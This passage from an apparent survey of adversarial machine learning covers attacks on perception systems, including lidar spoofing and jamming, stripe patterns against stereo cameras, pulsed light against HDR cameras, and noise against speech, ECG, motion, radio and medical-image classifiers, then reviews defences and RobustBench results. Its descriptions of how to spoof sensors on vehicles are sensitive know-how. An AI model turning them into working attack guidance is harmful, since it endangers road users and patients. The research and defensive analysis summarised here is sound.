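An echo after 33 nanoseconds means an object is about 5 metres away, and each further nanosecond adds 15 centimetres. A lidar cannot easily distinguish its own echo from another laser pulse of the same wavelength. If an attacker's pulse arrives 33 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point about 5 metres away, where there is nothing.

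Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested a laser attack that adds fake points to the readings of a Velodyne VLP-16, a lidar that fires 16 lasers in a fixed sequence as it rotates. The attacker's light sensor detects one of the lidar's pulses and starts a timer, which then fires the attacker's laser. Because the sequence is regular, the attacker can predict later pulses and choose the height, direction and distance of each fake point. Fake points can appear closer to the lidar than the attacker's laser is.

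The equipment could create about 100 fake points, 60 of them reliably, within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. A real car a few metres ahead produces many more points over a much wider angle. Cao and colleagues added their fake points to road data recorded by Baidu's driving project Apollo and ran Apollo's detector on the result. They replayed earlier attacks and tried 100 directions and 100 random shapes, but never produced a fake obstacle.

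The researchers then used the detector's gradients to arrange the points, much as an attacker computes noise for a picture. Optimisation alone succeeded only about 30% of the time, because it often got stuck in poor solutions. Starting it from many sampled positions raised the rate to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the fake obstacles made a moving car brake hard and kept another stopped at a traffic light.

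The laser experiments took place indoors, separately from the road recordings. These attacks were white-box, but *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) later presented one that needed no knowledge of the model and used up to 200 fake points.

Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine and Keio University could make only first-generation lidars detect fake objects of their choosing, according to Newswise's *Autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*. They could still hide real objects from a newer model, including five cars.

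An attacker can hide an object by firing pulses much faster than the lidar does. Nearly every measurement then picks up false echoes, and the object's points scatter at random. The attacker doesn't need to predict the lidar's timing, so randomising the timing doesn't prevent the attack. Fingerprinting stopped the first version of the attack, but a later version got around it using partial knowledge of when the lidar scans each direction.

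*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) notes that existing countermeasures can still leave a car unable to detect pedestrians. Once the lidar converts its signal to points, false points are statistically similar to real ones, so the paper's defence uses the full returning light signal instead.

Adding objects remains harder. Zhang, Luo and colleagues judge that it is still difficult to make a fake object appear within 5 metres of a car that uses a modern lidar and a robust detector. They consider it more practical to fake a vehicle farther away, provided the attacker can keep it moving convincingly from frame to frame.

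Fake points can also corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its own position. Many robots locate themselves by matching each lidar scan to earlier ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) injects points that shift this match, even in cities and buildings, where such attacks had usually failed because there were plenty of real features to match. The paper's defence compares the result with the vehicle's inertial sensors, which measure motion without light.

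### Stripes and flashing light against cameras

A stereo camera estimates depth from two lenses side by side. It finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far the point has shifted, which is called the disparity:

depth = focal length × distance between the lenses / disparity.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 0.2 metres apart, a disparity of 10 pixels means a depth of 20 metres. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a stripe in the left picture matches the next stripe in the right picture as well as it matches the correct one. Matching it to the next stripe gives a disparity of 20 pixels, so the object seems to be 10 metres away.

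The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes attacks based on this ambiguity. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of the pattern appeared close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. They found the weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work and also worked on the 2019 lidar study, points out that fences and other regular objects can cause the same error without an attacker.

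The team tested defences in simulation and on a real vehicle at a controlled site. One defence makes conventional algorithms recognise repeated patterns and avoid the wrong match. The university gives no success rates for the attacks or the defences, so it is hard to say how often a pattern would work on the road.

*Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a pulsing lamp against cameras that merge several exposures. Many cameras do this to capture scenes with both bright and dark areas, taking exposures of different lengths in quick succession. The merging software is designed for light that stays constant throughout, but long exposures generally collect more of the lamp's flashes than short ones. Depending on the camera, the merged picture may come out too dark, too bright or with little contrast.

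The tests covered eight cameras. Compared with steady light, the light pulses made 50.0% of frames extremely dark on an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% on a Wyze home-security camera. The pulses triggered the Wyze camera's low-visibility response in all ten trials. Steady light and flashes at random frequencies never triggered it, and steady light made that camera's picture brighter.

In another test, Domeke and colleagues used a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, in a stationary car. The area around a traffic cone was severely darkened in 23.0% of frames. The display also stopped showing the planned path or the warning that the path was blocked. The researchers do not say which part of the software caused this.

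The attacker needs a clear line of sight, and the effect is strongest at short range, in dim surroundings and with the lamp pointed almost directly at the camera. The attack does not cover cameras that capture the whole brightness range in one exposure. Domeke and colleagues built a defence that discards any exposure that doesn't match the others. In a night-time test, it caught all 756 corrupted exposures without rejecting any good ones, but they ran it in their own merging software, not inside a commercial camera.

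### Who can do this, and what limits them

Physical attacks have limits other than the norm of δ, and some require no knowledge of machine learning.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in an image file | Control of the file, and gradients from the target or a surrogate, or many queries | The norm of δ |
| Patch, glasses or stickers | A printer, access to the scene, and a pattern that someone has computed | Area, position and printable colours |
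| Fake lidar points | A laser, a light sensor, precise timing and accurate aim | The number of points, their angle and their stability |
| Lidar jamming | A fast pulsed laser and accurate aim | Laser power, distance and angle |
| Stripes against stereo cameras | A printed or projected repeating pattern | The pattern's size, spacing and position |
| Pulsed light | A bright flashing lamp with a clear view of the camera | Lamp strength, distance, angle and surrounding light |

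A patch takes skill to compute, but people without that skill can use it, and Brown and colleagues included a printable one in their paper for readers to try. Lidar attacks are instead hard to carry out. Jamming requires no model, but the attacker has to hit a small sensor on a moving car with a laser.

These attacks have no agreed equivalent of 8/255. One test may allow a larger sticker, a brighter lamp or a shorter distance than another, so their success rates cannot be compared the way robust accuracies at a fixed ε can.

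The attacks also differ in whether a better classifier would help. People can still read the altered stop sign, so a better classifier could too. It would not help with a jammed lidar, because nobody could find the missing car in the scattered points. Cao's fake obstacle falls between these cases. The sensor data were false, but 60 points in a narrow strip looked little like a vehicle, so a better detector might have rejected them.

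## Noise in sound, heartbeat, motion and radio signals, 2018 onward

The attack algorithms need only a list of numbers and a gradient, so they also work on signals other than light. Signals differ in what counts as small noise and in what the noise must withstand before it reaches the model.

### Speech recognition

Computers store speech as a series of air-pressure readings, typically 16,000 per second. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, an open speech recogniser that splits a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, the space and a blank (–). It then merges adjacent repeats and drops the blanks, so "hhe–ll–lo" becomes "hello".

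Many frame sequences spell the same phrase, so the probability of a phrase is the sum over all of them, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that sum. For a recording x and a chosen phrase t, the attacker looks for the δ that will

minimise ‖δ‖² + c·loss(x + δ, t), subject to 20·log₁₀(peak of δ / peak of x) ≤ τ.

The left side of the condition is the loudness of the noise relative to the recording in decibels (dB), which is the L∞ norm on a logarithmic scale. At −20 dB the noise's peak is a tenth of the recording's, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth. Each time the optimiser finds a solution, the attacker lowers τ and continues the search, stopping when the optimiser finds no more.

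Carlini and Wagner chose ten wrong phrases for each of 100 recordings and added noise that made DeepSpeech transcribe every phrase exactly. The noise averaged −31 dB, about 1/35 of the recording's peak. Making DeepSpeech transcribe nothing at all took less noise (under −45 dB), and making it transcribe a sentence from classical music took more (−20 dB). A single gradient-sign step could cause errors but could not produce a chosen phrase. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the preprocessing and the recurrent layers, which make the system much less linear than an image classifier.

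People can hear noise with a peak of 1/35, though they overlook a similar level, 8/255, in a photograph. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, asked listeners whether clips contained any background noise. Listeners reported noise in 19% of the clean clips and 66% of those altered by the 2018 method. Qin and colleagues then used auditory masking, the effect by which a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. Their attack computes a hearing threshold for each frequency and moment of the recording and penalises only the noise above it, so the noise can be fairly strong wherever the speech covers it. Listeners reported noise in 23% of these clips, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that for clean clips. The attack produced the chosen sentence in all 1,000 tests.

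### From the loudspeaker to the microphone

Neither attack survives being played aloud. In a room, the microphone records the direct sound plus many delayed, weakened echoes. Engineers describe these with a room impulse response h, which gives the strength of the echo at each delay:

recorded value at time n = sum over delays k of h(k)·x(n − k).

The remedy is to use the averaging method that produced the 3D-printed turtle, with random rooms instead of random camera angles. Qin and colleagues reached success rates of 63% to 65% in simulated rooms. The rate was 50% when they also used masking to hide the noise, and listeners still noticed noise in 83% of the clips.

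In *IMPERIO* (2019), Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues used real loudspeakers and microphones to attack Kaldi, another open recogniser. They made 20 adversarial examples per condition, played each usable one five times, and counted an example as successful only if Kaldi transcribed the target phrase without a mistake. In a room where echoes faded quickly, five of the 20 succeeded. With longer echoes the number fell to one and then none, although simulating longer impulse responses raised it to two. One example worked from outside an office through an open door.

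Schönherr and colleagues concluded that attackers do better without tailoring the noise to the room, because the general version came closer to the target phrase on average. By their stricter criterion, the two versions tied, with six full successes each out of 60. An attacker can prepare many candidates and needs only one that works, so a low success rate is less reassuring than it looks. But the attackers in these tests knew all of Kaldi's parameters, and the noise was loud, with roughly a sixth of the speech's power in the test with five successes out of 20.

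### Speech models since 2024

Adversarial noise has transferred much less well between speech recognisers than between image classifiers. According to *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), transfer is very limited even between systems with the same architecture, probably because the noise overfits the surrogate model used to create it.

However, many organisations now fine-tune the same public model (train it further) on their own recordings. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) computed noise on four public models, including two versions of OpenAI's Whisper, and played it to private versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The average word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by words spoken) rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, without any queries to the private models. The noise was at least 27 dB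 weaker than the speech. Up to 1,000 hours of fine-tuning did not remove the weakness. Training against noise from the public model, with further measures, cut the error rate under attack to 27.8%.

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, altered speech through the features of a separate speech model instead of adding noise to the recording. Their attack converts speech into these features, changes them slightly, and uses a vocoder, a network that generates sound, to turn them back into speech. They computed the attack on Whisper-small, the second-smallest Whisper model they tested. It did no better than older attacks on that model, but on a copy hardened by adversarial training it caused a word error rate of 71%, against 30% for the best older attack. The error rate was 53% on Whisper-large. The attack also transferred to recognisers built differently from Whisper,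 including Wav2Vec2, where the error rate was 42%. Its limit applies to the change in the features, so it doesn't measure how loud the change in the sound is and can't be compared with a limit in decibels.

*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) describes a third approach, a short universal sound that mutes Whisper when placed before almost any speech. The attacker doesn't need to compute a new sound for each recording. In tests by Liao and colleagues, a muting attack of this kind caused a 99.5% error rate on ordinary Whisper-small but only about 6% on the hardened copies, hardly more than on clean speech.

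The 2018 and 2019 attacks produced transcripts of sentences the attacker had chosen, while the recent ones have been shown only to ruin the transcript. A 92.6% error rate would make a dictation service useless, but it is not evidence that an outsider could make a voice assistant carry out a particular command.

### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage over time. Smartwatches take one with a single pair of contacts, and software checks it for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Han, Hu and colleagues attacked a network that had won a public competition on this task (*Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, 2019; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2020). The network sorts recordings of 9 to 60 seconds into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise.

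Ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) fooled the network but left visible square steps in the ECG trace. The steps appear because neighbouring readings can have gradient entries of opposite sign, and PGD then moves them in opposite directions. The texture of a photograph hides such jumps, but they stand out in an ECG, which is a thin line on a blank background. They also look artificial because a heart does not produce square waves.

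Han and colleagues replaced each value of the noise with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, noise that alternates between +10 and −10 averages out to zero, while a jump from −10, −10 to +10, +10 becomes a ramp of −10, −5, +5, +10. Smoothing the noise after optimising it could destroy its effect, so the attack includes the smoothing in the optimisation. It adjusts the raw values, smooths them with five averaging windows of between 5 and 19 readings, and computes the gradient through the smoothing. The optimisation therefore tends to produce slow waves, because they survive the smoothing.

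The attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. Two heart specialists compared 250 altered recordings with the originals and judged that on average 98.6% still showed the same class of rhythm. In a second test, they tried to pick out the altered recording from each of 100 pairs containing an original and its altered version. They were right 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% with the smooth noise, where guessing would give 50%.

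These adversarial examples were also easy to vary. Han and colleagues added random noise to one of them 1,000 times and smoothed the results, and the network misclassified all 1,000. This does not suggest that such examples are rare or isolated. The researchers cautioned that the attack would be difficult to repeat on data from a real device, Medical Xpress reported in *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020).

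Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, found the same weakness in a network trained on PTB-XL, a large public ECG collection. Smooth noise lowered the network's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.796 to 0.532. Training on the same kind of noise kept the score under attack at 0.712, while one published noise-removal defence lowered it further, to 0.384. With no attack, the undefended network scored only 0.546 on recordings from a different collection, so changing the data source lowered its score about as much as the attack did.

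ECG studies often limit changes to at most 10 microvolts, around 1% of a typical heartbeat's main spike. *SCAR* (2025) argues that this limit, borrowed from work on images, makes universal noise clinically irrelevant. Its own method deforms the trace into shapes that resemble real disease. A cardiologist might then agree with the wrong diagnosis, so such a change doesn't test whether a network overreacts to invisible noise.

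### Motion sensors

Fitness trackers recognise walking, sitting or climbing stairs from an accelerometer, which measures acceleration along three axes. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, used 2.56-second windows at 50 readings per second, so each window holds 128 readings for each of the three axes, or 384 numbers. To compare different kinds of classifier, they reduced each window to 45 statistics and computed the adversarial noise on those statistics.

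The statistics were scaled to run from −1 to 1, and the noise budget was 0.5, a quarter of the full range. On one dataset, collected from 30 people with a phone at the waist, an iterative gradient-sign attack fooled its target neural network 99.8% of the time and five other types of classifier 84% to 90% of the time. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which seeks the smallest noise, fooled the network every time but the other classifiers only 7% to 44% of the time. Attacks on photographs show the same trade-off between keeping the noise small and fooling other classifiers.

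Making the other classifiers output "sitting" was harder. The iterative attack succeeded 25% to 42% of the time on that dataset, and on another it succeeded against one classifier in only 0.09% of cases. Transfer also fell sharply as the two models' training data became less alike. This matters more for wearables than for cameras, because the same walk produces different readings at the wrist, chest and ankle.

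Altering the statistics computed from a sensor's readings is easier than attacking the sensor itself. The program can change each of the 45 numbers separately, even into combinations that no real movement could produce, such as an average reading above the maximum. The high success rates therefore show that the classifiers are sensitive to changes in these numbers, but not that anyone could cause those changes by moving a watch.

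### Radio signals

Transmitters encode data by varying a radio wave's strength, frequency or timing, and a receiver that monitors unknown signals must identify the scheme in use. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2018) attacked a network that identifies which of 11 schemes a signal uses, given two numbers for each of 128 moments.

Nobody looks at these numbers, so Sadeghi and Larsson needed another definition of "small". They compared the power of the perturbation with that of the random noise present in any receiver, and called it imperceptible if the ratio was at most 1. Power depends on squared values, which makes L2 the natural norm. In decibels,

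perturbation-to-noise ratio = perturbation-to-signal ratio + signal-to-noise ratio.

If the signal is 10 dB stronger than the noise, a perturbation 10 dB weaker than the signal is as strong as the noise.

For each class, the attack follows the gradient toward that class and uses repeated halving to find the shortest step that changes the label. It then applies the shortest of these steps. When the perturbation was about as strong as the receiver's noise, the network misclassified every signal at all three signal strengths tested.

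This attack requires the attacker to know the signal in advance and to match it moment by moment. Sadeghi and Larsson removed both requirements with a universal perturbation, which they built from the main direction shared by the gradients of many signals. At a tenth of the signal's power, it halved the network's accuracy, while random jamming of equal power did far less damage. It worked nearly as well when they shifted it in time or computed it on a surrogate network with a different structure.

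They added the perturbation directly to the receiver's data. A real transmission also passes through a channel that weakens and distorts it. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020) simulated this channel and found that the classifiers were still vulnerable. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) uses the same definition of imperceptible and reports high accuracy under attack for a defence that adds random noise during training.

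### Medical images and the motive to change them

Medical scans are images, so attacks on image classifiers work on them without adaptation, and scans may be easier to attack than street scenes. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks in ophthalmology, points out that hospitals take scans in standard positions and light, so the noise does not have to survive changes in either. It also notes that most published medical classifiers share the same basic structure, which makes noise designed against one more likely to work on another.

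In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues show a photograph of a harmless mole that a network labels benign with over 99% confidence, then malignant with 100% confidence after faint noise is added. They focus on who would have a motive for such an attack. Money is a more likely motive than murder, and Finlayson told Axios for *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that there are far more effective ways to kill someone. American insurers use software to approve or refuse billions of claims a year, and Finlayson and colleagues describe how doctors already shape what that software reads. Some bill for a costlier service than they provided. Insurers also tend to refuse claims that list metabolic syndrome for obese patients, so a professional society advised its members to enter the codes for the syndrome's component conditions instead. Those codes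 are accurate, and using them changes the output from "denied" to "approved".

They expect fraud to escalate from simpler methods to adversarial noise. If an insurer pays to remove a mole only when its classifier flags the mole as suspicious, a fraudster would first send a photograph of someone else's mole. Computing noise would become worthwhile only once the insurer checked that the photograph showed the right patient. A company could likewise add noise to the scans taken after treatment in a drug trial. In 2019 they knew of no such attack in health care. The chest X-ray test on GPT-4.1 described earlier suggests, but does not prove, that newer general-purpose models are vulnerable too.

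Finlayson and colleagues suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each image at the moment of capture, so that an investigator can detect any later change. This would expose noise added to scans and ECGs, but not a doctor who tilts the camera to an angle that favours the desired answer.

### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Numbers the model reads | Usual meaning of "small" | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
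| Photograph or scan | 150,528 at 224 × 224 | 8/255 per value | Anyone who looks, or a radiologist |
| Speech | 16,000 per second | Decibels below the speech, or below the hearing threshold | Anyone in earshot |
| ECG | Thousands per recording | About 10 microvolts, and smooth | A clinician, if one reviews the trace |
| Motion | 384 per window, or 45 statistics | No settled rule; 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 in one study | Usually nobody |
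| Radio | 256 | No stronger than the receiver's own noise | Nobody |

In the linear example given earlier, the advantage of computed over random noise was the square root of the number of inputs, which is 388 for the photograph but only 16 for the radio signal. Attackers should therefore gain less from shorter inputs, yet a perturbation of the radio signal's 256 numbers still did far more harm than jamming.

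Making a perturbation invisible to people has little value in itself when nobody looks at the signal. A weak radio perturbation is useful because it takes less power to transmit and may escape automatic monitoring. These advantages do not apply to motion data, because someone who can rewrite a tracker's readings could replace them with a recording of a person sitting down.

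## Defences that broke and defences that held, 2014 onward

Most defences against adversarial examples stopped the attacks their designers tried but failed against attacks built specifically for them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that other researchers later showed to be ineffective. The two approaches that have lasted are training a model on adversarial examples and averaging a classifier's answers over randomly noised copies of the input.

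### Distillation, detectors and filters

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed defensive distillation in 2015. A designer trains one network, then trains a second on the first network's probabilities instead of plain labels. During training, both networks divide their scores by a "temperature", such as 100, before converting them to probabilities. To compensate, the second network learns scores about 100 times larger than usual. When the designer then removes the division, the scores are so large that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. On one network, the success rate of an existing attack fell from about 95% to below 0.5%.

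In 2016, Carlini and Wagner set out to break defensive distillation. Because their attack uses a network's scores instead of its probabilities, it fooled the distilled networks on every image.

Other designers left the classifier unchanged and added a detector to reject suspicious inputs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner broke ten of these detectors. If the detector is a neural network, it has a gradient too, so the attacker can treat "adversarial" as one more class and search for noise that makes a wrong class score higher than both the right class and "adversarial". Several detectors had worked only because they recognised noise from the attacks used to train them.

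A third group of defences tried to remove the noise. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested JPEG compression, reducing the number of colours, and rebuilding a picture from pieces of clean images. These filters stop an attacker who is unaware of them, much as printing destroyed fine noise in Kurakin's experiments, but one who knows about a filter can include it in the optimisation that produces the noise.

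### When the gradient disappears but the adversarial examples remain

Including a filter in an attack can be difficult because many filters have no useful gradient. Rounding, for example, can block a gradient-based search without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 114, 115 and 116 all become 128, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent (PGD) has no direction to follow. But an attacker with a budget of 8 can lower a value of 115 to 107, which rounds to 96. The classifier then receives a change of 32, four times the budget.

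Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described its main causes and a remedy for each:

- Rounding and similar operations have no useful gradient. The attacker runs the defence as it is, but computes the gradient through a smooth approximation of the operation. The simplest version is the straight-through estimator, which later defeated printing.
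- Random changes to the image or network make each gradient unreliable. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, as for the 3D-printed turtle.
- Long chains of repeated computation make the gradient shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient does not have to pass through the whole chain.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand white-box attacks but offered no formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. Among the six was a defence that transformed images before classifying them, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

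Gradient masking often leaves signs. An attacker who can set every pixel to any brightness can replace the picture with a different one, so accuracy should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the attack is failing for some reason other than the classifier's robustness.

Correcting a robustness estimate can take a long time, as it did for defence C in the earlier AutoAttack comparison. Its network keeps only the strongest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, and the set it keeps changes abruptly as the input changes. Its robust accuracy was 18.5% under AutoAttack. According to the public ranking RobustBench, more restarts and many more runs of Square Attack lowered this to 7.4%, and an attack designed for the defence reduced the robust accuracy of a related model to 0.16%.

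### Adversarial training

Adversarial training was one of the two ICLR defences that did not rely on masked gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained networks on one-step noise in 2014. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD instead and stated the aim as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ of loss(f(x + δ), y) ], subject to the norm of δ being at most ε.

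The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attacker alters. For each batch of images, the program computes noise against the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. It computes new noise for the next batch because the network has changed. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the method provides no proof of robustness.

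Adversarial training has held up against later attacks. Madry and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of about 46% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, and the model's accuracy under AutoAttack is still 44.04%.

Training on ten-step noise takes ten gradient calculations per image to make the noise and an eleventh to adjust the parameters, roughly eleven times the computation of ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter reduced this in *Fast is better than free* (2020) by taking a single gradient-sign step from a random start. Their network has a robust accuracy of 43.21% on RobustBench. A similar network trained with ten steps reached 44.28% in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. One-step training can fail suddenly partway through, when the network learns to resist the one-step attack but loses nearly all its accuracy under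 PGD.

Hundreds of papers have tried to improve on the basic method, and the gains depend on which attack is used to test them. An amplification module, which rescales a network's internal signals, raised robust accuracy by 9.5 percentage points against 20-step PGD but by only 3.0 against AutoAttack. CIFS, an older module in the same comparison, gained 2.2 points against PGD and lost 0.6 against AutoAttack.

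### Outside the budget trained for

Training a network against L∞ noise of 8/255 exposes it only to changes of at most 8/255 of the full range in each pixel value. The training objective doesn't cover L∞ noise of 16/255, noise that changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest alone, or adversarial patches.

Adversarial training can reduce accuracy under other conditions. In *RobustBench*'s software guide, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network classifies 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones get 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable example, because adversarial training improves average accuracy across the full set of simulated corruptions, which also includes blur and random noise.

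Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar limit with visible changes. Networks fine-tuned on photographs partly covered by coloured geometric masks coped better with masks of a different structure, but not with masks of different colours. A defender who trains on examples of attacks therefore has to guess fairly well what the attacker will do.

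### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing provides a proof of robustness rather than a guess. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). To classify an image, the system makes many copies and adds independent noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy. It then runs an ordinary classifier on all the copies and returns the most common class.

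Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. No perturbation with an L2 norm below

radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is

0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

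The proof uses the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. A perturbation of length r moves the centre of the cloud by r, but most of the new cloud lies where the old one did, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case for the defender, p_A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and p_B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The two become equal when r reaches the radius. In the example, r/σ is then 1.28 and both probabilities are 0.5. The proof applies to any classifier, including a network of any size, and it holds against attacks not yet invented.

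A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.64, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image, changes each value by less than half a brightness step. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has far fewer values, it changes each by about three steps. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same votes, but the classifier makes more mistakes because it has to recognise objects through heavier noise.

Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the system estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the provable radius is only about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. For 49% of ImageNet pictures, the smoothed classifier was right and provably stayed right within a radius of 0.5.

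Other proofs work through a network layer by layer, tracking how far each output could move. One network on RobustBench, trained to suit such proofs, has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and its measured accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. These figures are so close that there is little doubt about the true robust accuracy. The same network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

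### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, learn to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. In diffusion purification, a defender uses one as a filter, adding random noise to an image to drown out the attacker's noise and then using the model to remove both.

The robustness of a diffusion model used as a plain filter has been hard to measure, because the attacker's gradient has to pass through many random denoising steps. Later tests that computed this gradient more carefully and averaged it over the randomness found much lower robust accuracy than the first papers reported. Croce and colleagues accept only defences that have nonzero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying, because defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder. They make an exception for defences with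 proofs of robustness.

Combined with smoothing, the same filter improves certified robustness. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) puts a diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier, so that the classifier receives nearly clean pictures even when σ is large. At a radius of 0.5, this raised the certified share of ImageNet pictures to 71%, without any adversarial training. In a talk that year, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini called certified robustness on ImageNet the result that had surprised him most. The remaining drawback is the extra computation, since every noisy copy must also go through the diffusion model.

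### The standing on RobustBench

RobustBench lists robust accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack where someone has found one. The table gives the best CIFAR-10 model from each year with a new record, for L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, as ranked in April 2026.

| Year published | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% | None |
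| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% | Unlabelled photographs |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% | Photographs |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% | Photographs |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% | 50 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 300 million synthetic images |

All of these models use adversarial training. Much of the later gain came from larger networks and more training images. The leading model used 6,000 synthetic images for every real one in CIFAR-10's training set, but an attacker can still fool it on about 21% of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

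On ImageNet the standard budget is only 4/255. The best model listed in May 2026 classifies 78.62% of unaltered pictures correctly and has a robust accuracy of 59.68%, compared with 76.52% and 0% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The ImageNet ranking may be out of date. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports training on about a billion images from the web and beating the previous L∞ record by 11.4 points, which would mean a robust accuracy of roughly 71%, but its model is not on the list.

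Even top-ranked defences can have inflated robustness scores. MeanSparse, a module that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals, reached 75.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, enough for first place. An attack that used a smooth approximation of the module's gradient cut this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without the module. The gain had come from gradient masking, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had described six years earlier.

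### A ceiling, and what more data buys

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the leading CIFAR-10 model, also estimated how far the approach can go. It measured how robust accuracy grows with the size of the network and of the training set, and extended the curves. According to Zimmerli and colleagues, the result was that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Part of the reason is that some pictures altered within the budget also fool people. Noise of 8/255 on a picture of 32 × 32 pixels can occasionally make a cat look like something else. A model that still answers "cat" is then hardly more correct than one that doesn't, so a score of 100% would be the wrong target.

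Zimmerli and colleagues tested whether larger ordinary training sets alone make image models harder to attack. They used masks, pasted objects, simulated corruptions and changes in artistic style against 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with a rate 13.4 points lower. On their fitted line, the rate drops from about 36% with the smallest training set to 23% with the largest, which has about 18,000 times as many images.

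Models trained on more data also tend to be larger in this sample, so the 3.2 points are not the effect of data alone. None of these attacks used gradients, so the study is evidence about visible changes and gives no reason to expect that web-scale data alone would protect a model against PGD.

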